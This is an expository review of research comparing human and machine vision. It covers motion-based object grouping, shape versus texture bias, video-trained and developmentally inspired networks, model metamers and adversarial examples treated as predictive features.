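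The newest models in the table are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. There seem to be no public SpookyBench results for those leading systems, and no independent replication of the benchmark's findings. Related tests give mixed evidence about how newer models would do. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find anomalies in ordinary videos. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL found 56.2% of the spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, and the 7-billion version found 19.3%. For anomalies in time, such as shuffled frames or reversed actions, the larger model found 2.8% and the smaller one 2.9%. A larger model of the same kind may therefore be no better at using motion.

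Newer encoders may be more sensitive to time. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) used a similarity score to compare how four video encoders represented noise that stayed the same throughout a clip and noise that changed in every frame. The two kinds of noise differed by 0.014 for V-JEPA 2.1 and by approximately zero for V-JEPA 2. The difference for V-JEPA 2.1 is tiny, and detecting that noise changes is much easier than finding a word in it.

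A current system that can run code might solve SpookyBench without a better encoder, by calculating the optical flow and inspecting the result. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that tools added about 20 percentage points on a different set of 840 hard video questions. A high score achieved this way would show that the whole system can solve the task, but not that its vision encoder groups by common fate.

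### Matching features or filtering pixels

Tangemann and colleagues tested more directly which kinds of motion processing work without familiar surfaces. They compared 40 optical-flow networks with a 1998 neuroscience model by Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger. Simoncelli and Heeger designed the model to explain recordings from neurons in area MT, a part of the brain's visual cortex that responds to motion.

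An optical-flow network computes a list of learned features at each position in two video frames. For each position in the first frame, it looks for the position in the second whose features match best, and takes the displacement between them as the motion. This works well for a striped shirt or a car's headlight, which resemble things in the training videos. Random dots may produce features that the network can't match reliably, because its training never required it to tell such patterns apart.

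The neuroscience model instead measures motion energy. If you cut one row of pixels out of every frame and stack the rows, earliest at the top, a still dot leaves a vertical line. A dot that moves one pixel to the right per frame leaves a slanted line, and a faster dot leaves a flatter one. The line's slant therefore depends on the dot's direction and speed. The model detects slants with filters, which are like a convolutional network's kernels but also extend over several frames. It applies them directly to the pixels, so it makes little difference whether the slanted line came from a headlight or a dot.

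A single filter covers such a small area that its response is ambiguous. If a long diagonal edge drifts past a small hole, the view through the hole is the same whether the edge moves right, down or both. The model's second stage therefore combines filters to find a motion consistent with all their responses. The model also averages responses over nearby positions and divides them by the overall level of activity, which makes it less sensitive to contrast.

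Tangemann and colleagues attached the same small segmentation network to each motion estimator. They trained only the segmentation networks, using 901 realistic computer-generated videos of an object moving in front of a moving background. They then tested them on 100 new videos and on versions of them in which 500 short-lived dots reproduced the same motion. The videos used to train the segmentation networks contained no such dots.

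The overlap score is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

| Motion estimator | Ordinary videos | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++, the best flow network on ordinary videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMFlow, the best flow network on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
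| Motion energy, original weights | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Motion energy, all weights trained from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

FlowFormer++ lost nearly all its accuracy on dots, although the motion was the same. Newer flow networks mostly did worse on dots than older ones, though GMFlow was an exception. The motion-energy model takes nine frames at a time and flow networks take only two, so Tangemann and colleagues also tried giving flow networks nine. Scores on ordinary videos improved somewhat, but the gap on dots widened. A more elaborate segmentation network didn't help either, scoring 0.026 on dots.

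The last row of the table bears on the claim about SpookyBench, because the network trained from scratch had exactly the same architecture as the successful one. With the original weights, this architecture segments moving dots fairly well, but training on ordinary videos produced weights that fail on them. Even when Tangemann and colleagues started from the original filters and adjusted them during training, the score on dots fell from 0.600 to 0.468, while the score on ordinary videos rose from 0.759 to 0.804. A network apparently does better on ordinary videos if it uses appearance along with motion. A network can therefore fail on noise because of what it has learned, even if its design would allow it to succeed.

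The SpookyBench experiments partly support this. The algorithm that drew the lines there also compares two frames, but it uses local brightness patterns instead of learned features. It worked well enough on noise for the models to name most of the objects. Comparing only two frames is therefore not a barrier in itself, and the learned features are more likely to be the problem.

To compare these models with people, Tangemann and colleagues showed 12 people one-second videos of a shape made of dots moving across a background of dots. After each video, the person had to remember the shape's outline to pick it out from two plain shapes. The models segmented the same videos, and the experimenters counted the shape that overlapped more with the predicted region as the model's choice. People clearly outperformed all the flow networks, many of which performed close to chance. The motion-energy model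 did about as well as the best participants.

People don't necessarily use the same computation as the model. Several participants reported sometimes pressing the wrong key, which lowers human scores but not model scores. The task also measures only which of two shapes people pick, not exactly where they see the border.

### Grouping parts that move in different directions

In both SpookyBench's words and these dot shapes, all the parts of an object move the same way, which is a simple kind of common fate. But when a wheel turns, its left side may move up while its right side moves down, and people still see one wheel. *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that can group such parts because it looks for a single rigid motion that accounts for all of them.

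GenMatter starts from measurements of where points are and how they move. It groups the points into particles, small blobs that each stand for a bit of matter, and the particles into clusters, which stand for objects. Every cluster has a centre c, a shift t and a rotation R. The model expects a particle at position p to move by

v = t + (R − I)(p − c)

where I is the rotation that changes nothing. Suppose a cluster turns by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, without shifting. A particle ten pixels to the right of the centre moves up by about one pixel, and a particle ten pixels to the left moves down by about one. A rule that grouped parts by direction would split this object in two. GenMatter can assign both particles to one cluster because the same R explains both movements. It also allows each particle to deviate a little from the expected motion, so that an object can bend.

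The program begins with a rough grouping and improves it in rounds. In each round it reassigns points to particles and particles to clusters, favouring the best fit in position and motion, and then re-estimates the motion of each cluster. Because the reassignment is partly random, repeated runs can end with different groupings. The share of runs that put two points in the same object measures how ambiguous the video is.

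Li and colleagues tested this measure on 27 videos of moving and flickering dots. They asked 150 people, 50 per video, whether a red dot and a green dot belonged to the same object, and ran GenMatter 50 times on each video. GenMatter's answers accounted for 86% of the variation in human accuracy between videos (r² = 0.86), compared with 4% for FlowSAM, a segmentation network that uses optical flow, and 35% and 41% for versions of GenMatter without the cluster level.

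People and the model also made some of the same mistakes. In one video with slow sliding motion, 84% of people wrongly judged that the dots belonged to the same object, as did the model in 88% of its runs. Shared errors like this are better evidence of a shared strategy than shared correct answers are. But the result comes from only 27 videos, based on nine underlying scenes, so it is unclear how far it extends.

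In a second test, Li and colleagues rendered 140 short videos of rotating objects with the same texture as their background. GenMatter's overlap score was 0.72 and FlowSAM's was 0.67, a much smaller difference than on the dots. GenMatter measured motion in these videos with RAFT, one of the flow networks that had done badly on dots in the study by Tangemann and colleagues, but it had used a different method for its own dot videos. So the grouping procedure works on both kinds of video, but no single version of the complete system has handled both from the raw pixels.

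*CAMotion* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 474 videos of 151 camouflaged species and had annotators mark the animals' outlines. Annotators could spend up to 20 minutes on an image, yet more than 60% of their first attempts failed a check by other annotators and experts. Eighteen detection models did notably worse on these videos than on earlier collections, especially when the animals were small, partly hidden or more than one. Unlike the noise in SpookyBench, these frames still contain some evidence of the animal, so a low score can't be attributed solely to a failure to use motion.

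### How much ordinary video tests depend on motion

A model can fail completely on SpookyBench and still do well on most tests of video understanding. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard to tell whether a better score on such a test comes from seeing more, reasoning better in language or prior knowledge. Song and colleagues audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks by removing some of the input, mostly using Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. They counted a benchmark as broken if a model with restricted input came within five percentage points of the score with the full video.

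On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, models came that close without any frames, using only the questions, the answer options or other items from the same test. On another 27, they needed only a single frame or written captions of separate frames. Song and colleagues also shuffled the frames for 51 benchmarks, leaving each picture intact. With the frames shuffled, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. They kept more than 90% on six of 15 benchmarks described in their papers as tests of reasoning about time.

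These benchmarks probably test motion even less than the shuffling results suggest. The models received 32 frames per video, or about one every 19 seconds for a ten-minute video. Frames that far apart don't capture movement, so shuffling them mostly tests whether the order of events matters. More frames did raise scores by at least five points on 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos average five minutes or more, and scores on nine were still rising at 600 frames.

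Some newer benchmarks require frames to be in the right order. They use pairs of nearly identical videos with different answers. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends this method because appearance alone can't distinguish the videos in a pair. On one of these benchmarks, *TimeBlind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 3.0% with shuffled frames and 1.5% with no video.

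Training can also make a model rely more on frame order. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained for this purpose scored 58.1% on paired questions with the full video, 13.2% with shuffled frames and 7.4% with one frame. Chance was 13.3%. But the objects in these videos are visible in individual frames, so a model can recognise a hand and a cup in each frame and then compare their positions over time. In SpookyBench, an observer has to compare frames before it can recognise anything.

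## Learning from video instead of photographs

Training on repainted photographs made a network rely on shape, but people must rely on shape for some other reason, since they don't learn to see from such photographs. One hypothesis is that people favour shape because they learn to see from a moving world. Human vision evolved with moving input, and every sighted child learns from it, whereas an image classifier learns from unconnected snapshots. When a cat crosses a lawn, its whole body moves against the grass, and as it turns, its shape can be seen from different sides. A photograph shows neither, so a classifier may rely on the texture of the fur instead. If the hypothesis is right, video-trained models should rely on shape more than image-trained models do, and their answers should be closer to people's.

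However, a network that learns whatever persists through a clip could learn texture just as well as shape. A cat's fur also looks much the same from one frame to the next, often more so than its outline, which changes whenever the cat turns or sits down. Video would favour shape only if training made the network use the information that motion adds. Training on ordinary video doesn't always do this. The optical-flow networks that failed on moving dots had learned from moving scenes, but they still depended on familiar surfaces.

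A rival explanation is that networks rely on texture because of their design. In a convolutional network, a repeating pattern such as fur or brickwork activates the same kernel hundreds of times. If the last stage averages over all positions, as ResNet-50's does, these responses add up, while an outline contributes only along a thin line. If this explanation is right, a convolutional network would rely more on texture than shape even if it learned from video. But training on the stylised pictures made networks rely more on shape than texture without any change to their design, which is evidence against a strong version of the explanation. Convolution could still make texture easier to learn when both cues are available.

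### How infants divide a scene

Infants can't describe what they see, so experimenters usually infer it from how long the infants look at different displays. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) review these experiments in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* and conclude that infants of three to four months rely almost exclusively on motion to divide a scene into objects. Three-month-olds treat two touching objects as separate if they move relative to each other, but as one unit if they stay still, even when they differ in texture, shape or colour. Adults use both motion and appearance.

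When a block hides the middle of an object, such as a rod, and the two visible ends move together, infants perceive one connected object. They do so just as strongly when the visible parts differ in colour and texture, so common fate (shared motion) seems to outweigh similarity at this age. The ability is probably not present at birth. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites infant studies that found the first evidence of it at about two months and robust performance at four.

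"Almost exclusively" may be too strong. Rutar and colleagues mention other experiments in which infants of the same age also grouped by proximity, connectedness and common region. They are also inconsistent about stationary objects at different depths, reporting in one place that infants separated them and in another that infants did not.

Rutar and colleagues suggest that infants first build rough models of objects from moving surfaces and only later learn the finer regularities that the static Gestalt principles describe. A child would then learn from motion where objects end and could apply this knowledge to things that stay still. They add that nobody has tested this account yet.

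Even if this idea is correct, it concerns segmentation, while the shape-bias test concerns naming. An infant who knows exactly where a cat ends could still recognise it by its fur rather than its shape. Children do come to favour shape in naming, choosing it in about 88% of the conflict pictures by the age of four to six. By then they have watched things move for years, but they have also handled objects and learned words, so their preference could have several causes.

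One of those causes may be poor eyesight. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, propose that this poor start helps people learn to rely on shape. They point to children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgery, these children can have lasting difficulty recognising things by the arrangement of their parts. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the children missed some stages of the usual slow improvement in vision.

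The children see motion after surgery, so later exposure to it evidently doesn't make up for everything they missed. But in their first months they lacked both clear moving input and the usual gradual sharpening of vision, so we can't tell from their difficulties which matters more. Experiments with networks can separate the two, because the experimenter controls everything the network receives.

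### A network that learns what stays stable

In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on video with a method they call VITO. The trained network takes one still image at a time, so researchers can give it the same tests as a network trained on images.

Training starts with a 2.56-second clip. A program picks frames from it at random and crops, flips, blurs or recolours each one. With photographs, crops may cover as little as 8% of the picture. VITO's crops cover at least 40% of the frame, because a video frame often contains several objects and two small crops might show different ones.

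The network turns each cropped frame into a grid of number lists, one for each area of the frame. A small additional network, the attention module, gives every area a weight, and the program takes a weighted average of the lists. It does this at two depths of the network and combines the results, so that small and large features both count. Frames from the same clip should end up with similar representations, and frames from different clips with different ones. The training minimises this quantity:

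loss = −log [ e^s / (e^s + e^n₁ + e^n₂ + …) ]

Here s is the similarity between two frames of the same clip, and each n is the similarity between one of those frames and a frame from another video. Suppose s is 3 and the two n values are 1 and 0. The fraction is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If s were only 1, the loss would be 0.86. The network can lower the loss by representing properties that persist through the clip and differ between clips. The attention module can lower it by giving more weight to areas that help match the frames, such as a cat that stays in view, and less to grass that the camera leaves behind.

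To compare the result with people, Parthasarathy and colleagues measured how closely a map of the areas that matter to each network matched maps of the areas that matter to people. They also measured error consistency on four kinds of picture that require recognizing objects by shape: edge drawings, shape-texture conflict pictures, blurred pictures and pictures covered in noise. The table gives both measures, with a dash where they did not report one for a network.

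| Network | How it learned | Match to human maps | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCLR | Unlabelled photographs | 21.4 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 34.4 | 0.329 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 41.8 | – |
| Harmonized network | Trained to match human maps | 45.5 | – |
| Stylised training | Stylised and ordinary photographs | – | 0.330 |
| Robust training | Photographs with misleading pixel changes | – | 0.389 |
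| R3M | First-person video with text | – | 0.054 |
| VITO | Video | 47.7 | 0.422 |

VITO comes first on both measures, and on the maps it even beats a network that was trained to match people. But the experimenters made the maps in two different ways. For VITO and CLIP, they used the weights of the attention layers. For the other networks, they calculated how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, which tends to produce speckled maps. Attention maps start from a coarse grid and are smoother, as human maps are. On the maps, the fairest comparison is therefore probably with CLIP, which VITO beats by 5.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

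The error-consistency figures are better evidence because they come from the same procedure for all the networks. Stylised training raises shape bias considerably but made no difference here (0.330 against 0.329), which fits the earlier finding that it barely improves scores on the visual anagrams. Parthasarathy and colleagues call their measure "ceiled" error consistency, presumably because they scaled it by how well people agree with each other, so the values aren't comparable with the κ values given earlier. Before the test, they trained the last stage of every network on ImageNet's validation pictures, and the test pictures are altered versions of pictures from that set. All the networks had this advantage, so it should affect the ranking less than the absolute scores.

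R3M is the clearest reason not to credit video alone for a model's similarity to people. It also learns by comparing frames at different times, using Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded from their own point of view. Yet its errors overlap with people's hardly more than expected by chance. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute this to poor transfer from Ego4D to the categories in the test, and they note that R3M named only 13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy that far below people's limits error consistency by itself, so R3M's score is little evidence of whether it uses shape. Its results do show that a network can learn from hours of moving scenes and still recognise very few of the objects in photographs.

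### What the choice of videos contributes

VITO avoided R3M's problem because Parthasarathy and colleagues chose its videos to resemble ImageNet. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they collected 5,000 clips with the category's name or a synonym in the title. They then used an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to classify the first 100 frames of each clip. They kept a clip only if the network's top prediction matched the category in at least one of those frames, which left about 1.18 million of the 5 million clips.

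It is hard to say how much of VITO's likeness to people comes from motion. The network learned from videos of the same categories that appear in the test. It also benefited indirectly from ImageNet's labels, because a classifier trained on them selected the clips. VITO differs from MoCLR, its closest image-trained counterpart in the table, in its training pictures, crop size, attention module and use of two depths, as well as in the time between frames.

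Some further experiments separate these factors, but most of them instead measure how well the finished network can learn to segment photographs. Parthasarathy and colleagues removed motion by training MoCLR on single frames. With frames from Kinetics, a collection of clips of human actions, it scored 6.8 percentage points lower on segmentation than with ImageNet photographs. With frames from AudioSet, another video collection, it scored 5 points lower. With frames from the curated videos, it scored 1.6 points higher than with AudioSet frames, but still lower than with ImageNet photographs.

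They also varied the time between frames. When they halved the length of VITO's clips to 1.28 seconds, its segmentation score fell by one point, and lengthening them to 3.2 seconds made little difference. Wider gaps in time therefore seem to help the network learn, which supports the hypothesis. But the choice of pictures had a larger effect than clip length, and neither necessarily has the same effect on how closely the network resembles people.

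VITO was also more robust than image-trained networks to changes that occur in real video. In one test, a network has to name an object in a clear frame and then in nearby frames where it is harder to recognise. VITO scored 70.6% on the clear frames and 57.2% on the hardest nearby ones, compared with 67.7% and 52.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This advantage would be expected from a network that has learned to represent neighbouring frames alike, whichever cues it uses.

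### Photographs through a child's eyes

Lu and colleagues trained networks on photographs rather than video. Over the course of training, they changed the blur, colour and contrast of the photographs to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. They call this a developmental visual diet. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represents two months of life. Every test uses sharp, full-colour pictures.

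The amount of blur follows measurements of how sharply people see at each age. Visual acuity of 20/600 means a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal vision can see from 600. To simulate this in a picture 224 pixels wide, the program spreads each pixel with a bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of about nine pixels. At normal adult acuity, the standard deviation is 0.3 pixels. For colour, the program mixes a grey version of the picture with the coloured one and gradually increases the share of colour.

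For contrast, the program first breaks the picture down into wave patterns. Broad waves describe large light and dark areas, and fine waves describe details. It then deletes every wave whose strength falls below a limit:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, C is contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings the experimenters choose. Suppose β is 0.0001 and λ is 50 months. At birth, C is 0, so every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one is removed. If C has reached 0.8 at 100 months, the limit falls to 0.0001 × 0.2 / 2, or a hundred-thousandth of the strongest wave, and the picture keeps much more detail. Lu and colleagues found that the strong waves mainly preserve an object's overall structure, while the weak ones mostly carry texture.

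An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 0.34. With the developmental diet, the same design reached 0.90, close to the adult score of about 0.96. There is a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. A network trained on a version of the diet meant to balance the two reached 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. One trained on a version tuned for accuracy reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% compared with 63.0%.

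Earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had focused on blur, so Lu and colleagues also trained networks with each change separately. Blur alone raised the shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur and colour together raised it to 0.44. Contrast alone raised it to 0.73, and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between blur and contrast is probably too large to be due to chance.

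The order of the changes matters too. A control network that received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order gave fewer shape answers and more texture answers than the network that followed the order of human development. The second network's stronger preference for shape therefore doesn't come only from giving fewer texture answers. This preference appeared early, at a simulated age of about 20 months, and persisted as the pictures became sharper. Apparently, a network that learns to use outlines while textures such as fur are barely visible keeps using them when the textures become clear.

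These results also weaken the explanation based on convolution. The diet raised shape bias in eight other designs, including vision transformers, and the convolutional ResNet-50 came close to the human score with its design unchanged. Suitable training pictures can therefore outweigh any advantage convolution gives to texture.

A network can have a near-human shape bias without perceiving shapes nearly as well as people do. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which parts of a natural scene form one of 16 abstract shapes. They say people recognise such shapes effortlessly. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of them, one trained on stylised pictures 14.3%, and the best network trained on the developmental diet 36.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger model that is now several generations old, identified 21.2%. The developmental diet thus helped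 networks use shape information spread across an image far more than stylised training did.

### Using motion to mark the borders of objects

VITO uses motion only indirectly, since it never calculates where anything moves. Liang and colleagues use motion to train a network to find where one object ends and another begins, which is closer to what infants seem to learn from motion.

The process started with about 2,700 hours of driving videos. An existing program estimated the optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames). A simple procedure then put two neighbouring pixels in the same object if their flow differed by less than 1.5, and ignored groups of fewer than 100 pixels. This produced rough object masks for 48 million pictures without any human labels.

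Objects don't have to move by themselves for this to work. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby object shifts further across the picture than a distant one:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × camera movement / distance

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre, a road sign ten metres away shifts by 50 pixels and a building 50 metres away shifts by ten. The flow therefore jumps at the edge of the sign, even though the sign and the building stand still. Liang and colleagues use this jump as evidence of a border. The evidence is imperfect because an object that touches its background at the same depth produces no jump.

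The masks are then used to train a network that takes single pictures. The network produces a list of numbers for each position. Training pulls two positions' lists together if the positions are in the same object, and pushes them apart to a distance of at least 1 if they are in different objects. For example, the penalty for a pair in different objects is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, at a distance of 0.4, and zero at a distance of 1. Training leaves out pairs of background positions, because the background may contain objects that the flow did not reveal.

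The trained network distinguishes separate objects in still pictures, including some that the masks had missed, such as distant cars and pedestrians. Liang and colleagues contrast this with DINO and CLIP, whose representations mainly reflect categories, so two cars side by side have similar representations. Their network also separated cats, hands and tools in indoor videos, although it was trained only on street scenes. This evidence consists of selected example pictures.

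They measured the benefit on driving tasks. In 3D object detection, their smallest transformer reached 43.0% average precision, against 42.1% for the same design trained on labelled photographs. The largest reached 47.3%, against 45.9%. The gains are modest, but they come from training without labels. Adding DINO's representations improved distance estimates further, so learning from motion seems to supply something that training on photographs doesn't.

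None of these tasks measures shape bias or similarity to people. The network may also differ from people because it learned to represent whole objects so uniformly that it can hardly tell their parts apart, whereas a person sees both a cat and its ears. Liang and colleagues also tried first-person and web videos, which are roughly the kind of input infants learn from, but errors in the estimated flow limited the results.

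### Models and people watching the same clips

The comparisons with people so far used still pictures. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of people doing everyday things, often together. At least ten people had rated each video on eight scales, including how far apart the people in it are, whether they face each other, whether they are communicating and how pleasant the scene is. Four other people had watched the videos in a brain scanner.

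The researchers compared these data with 348 image models, eight video models and a set of language models. For each model, they used 200 videos to find weights that convert its representation into human ratings, and then predicted the ratings of the other 50. A model does well on this test if simple weights can extract the relevant information from its representation. The image models processed seven frames of each video, and the researchers averaged the results, which discards the order of the frames.

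Video models predicted most ratings no better than image models. On average, they did better for only three of the eight ratings, communication, pleasantness and emotional intensity. The best single model was an image model for distance, facing and the size of the scene, and a language model for all the ratings of actions, social contact and emotion. The language models received only sentences that people wrote about each video. Those people had been asked to describe actions and interactions, which gave the language models an advantage. Even so, most of the language models fell short of the level at which people agree with each other.

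Video models have a clearer advantage in predicting brain activity. They were better than image models at predicting activity in the motion area MT and in regions that respond to bodies, objects and social interactions, but had no significant advantage in early visual cortex. Learning from video may therefore bring a model's representations closer to some stages of human vision without making its judgements about a scene much more humanlike.

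Eight video models are a small sample for this conclusion, and they include designs from 2018 and 2021. They also learned from Kinetics, whose clips show human actions, while the image models learned from other collections. The video models' advantage in regions that respond to bodies could come from having more people in their training data, whether or not those people were moving. *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) has since collected more than 56,000 similarity judgements on 250 such videos. These judgements allow a broader comparison than eight fixed scales because people decide for themselves which similarities matter.

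### How far the hypothesis holds

The hypothesis is right that the input matters, since networks of the same design range from a strong preference for texture to a nearly human preference for shape, depending on the pictures they learned from. But motion isn't necessary to raise shape bias. Stylised pictures and the developmental diet both raised it with still images by making texture less useful, either throughout training or at its start. A child's early input is blurred and low in contrast as well as moving, so the human preference for shape could come as much from poor early eyesight as from motion.

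Training on video doesn't guarantee humanlike vision either. R3M and V-JEPA 2 both learned from video, but R3M recognised few objects in photographs, and V-JEPA 2 stayed close to chance at detecting shapes in SpookyBench's moving noise. A video model can often meet its training goal using appearance alone. The evidence is stronger that motion helps show where objects begin and end. Infants appear to use it this way, and the network trained by Liang and colleagues learned to separate objects using little besides motion.

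A more direct test would train the same architecture twice on the same video frames. Each training pair would be two frames about two seconds apart in one run and two crops of a single frame in the other, with everything else the same. If the network trained on pairs of different frames did better on conflict pictures, isolated outlines and visual anagrams, only the time between frames could explain the difference.

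## Images that look the same to one observer and different to the other

The tests described so far each began with a cue the experimenters chose in advance, such as an outline, a texture or a shared motion, so they can miss differences that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can avoid this problem by working backwards from a network's internal activity. They can search for a picture that produces the same activity as a photograph, then check whether people recognise it. They can also search for a change that people barely notice but that alters the network's answer.

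### Building a picture from a network's activity

The classic example of metamers, physically different stimuli that look the same, comes from colour vision. A screen can imitate yellow light by mixing red and green, because the mixture affects the eye's receptors in the same way as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created the equivalent for artificial neural networks, which they call model metamers.

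They gave a network a photograph and recorded its activity at one stage, meaning a layer or a group of layers. They then gave it random noise and adjusted the pixels in small steps to minimise this distance, leaving the network's weights unchanged:

distance = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of activity values for the photograph, and A′ is the list for the adjusted picture. The bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.5), the distance is 0.5 / 5, or 0.1. After 24,000 steps, the two lists generally had a correlation close to 1.

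A match at one stage carries over to all later stages, because each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. For example, a stage that averages pairs of values turns both (4, 0) and (2, 2) into 2, and no later stage can recover the difference. If the network labelled the photograph "cat", it should label the metamer "cat" too, even if the two pictures have very different pixels. Any system that recognises objects has to ignore some differences, such as where in the picture the cat is. The experiment tests whether a network ignores differences that matter to people.

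Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name the object in a metamer, without requiring it to look identical to the photograph. A person might notice a different shade of fur and still see a cat, and a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve the shade. The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, showed people each picture for 300 milliseconds, and had them choose from 16 categories.

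The experimenters tested ten vision networks, five of them trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. For most networks, metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

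The same thing happened with sound. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two-second speech recordings for two networks trained to recognise words. Twenty people listened to them and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from 793 options. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise, and people recognised far fewer words in them.

Networks that had learned from unlabelled photographs did no better at their last stages. Training on stylised pictures, which raises shape bias, made no measurable difference either. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label pictures correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it, did help. People recognised metamers from these networks more often, though still less often than they recognised photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

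### Quirks of individual networks

An image that one network classifies as a cat but that looks like noise to people can be unrecognisable to other networks too. When Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks, the others generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that people recognised tended to be those that other networks recognised too.

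Much of the difference therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. Training forces every network to treat cats on the left and right of a picture alike, because a network that didn't would make mistakes. But the training photographs contain nothing like these noisy patterns, so training does little to determine how a network responds to them. Two networks can agree on nearly all photographs and still respond differently to the same noise.

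People might have private quirks of this kind too. Nobody can check by the same method, because it requires complete access to the observer's internal activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since adversarial training reduced them in networks, as did a design change that keeps fine detail from turning into false patterns when a network shrinks its maps. A recognition system can therefore have fewer quirks than an ordinary network, but we can't infer from this how many a person has. *MAME* proposes a method that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, which could make this question easier to test.

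### Patterns that predict the label

A network can also classify two nearly identical pictures differently. Shifting the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a bear by a few levels out of 256 can make a network classify it as a truck, while a person still sees the same bear, perhaps with some faint noise. Computer scientists call such pictures adversarial examples, and many regarded them as flaws in the network or accidents of its training data.

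Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes often involve patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two categories, let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

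average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, so its usefulness is 0.5. If the worst small change to an image moves the feature's value by 0.1 towards the wrong category, its usefulness falls to 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the change moves the value by 1, the result is −0.5 and the feature indicates the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call this second kind of feature useful but non-robust.

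Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. The distinction between robust and non-robust features depends on which changes people count as small.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

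They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version the labels were random, so what a person could see in the picture barely helped predict them. In the other the labels followed a fixed rule, with every dog labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", for example. A person who learned from this second set would get every ordinary picture wrong, calling dogs cats and cats ships.

The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

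| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most surprising result is in the last row. The visible dog in each picture labelled "cat" was a perfectly reliable cue during training, but relying on it would have produced wrong answers in the test. The networks still learned enough from the slight alterations to classify many ordinary photographs correctly.

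Different networks probably share many of these features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to mislead a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This would make sense if those designs relied on features similar to the ResNet-50's.

In another experiment directly relevant to metamers, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until a network's activity near its last stage matched its activity for a target photograph. When they used an ordinary network, the result still looked more like the starting photograph than the target. Yet new networks trained on such pictures, with the targets' labels, did well on ordinary photographs, even when their design differed from the first network's.

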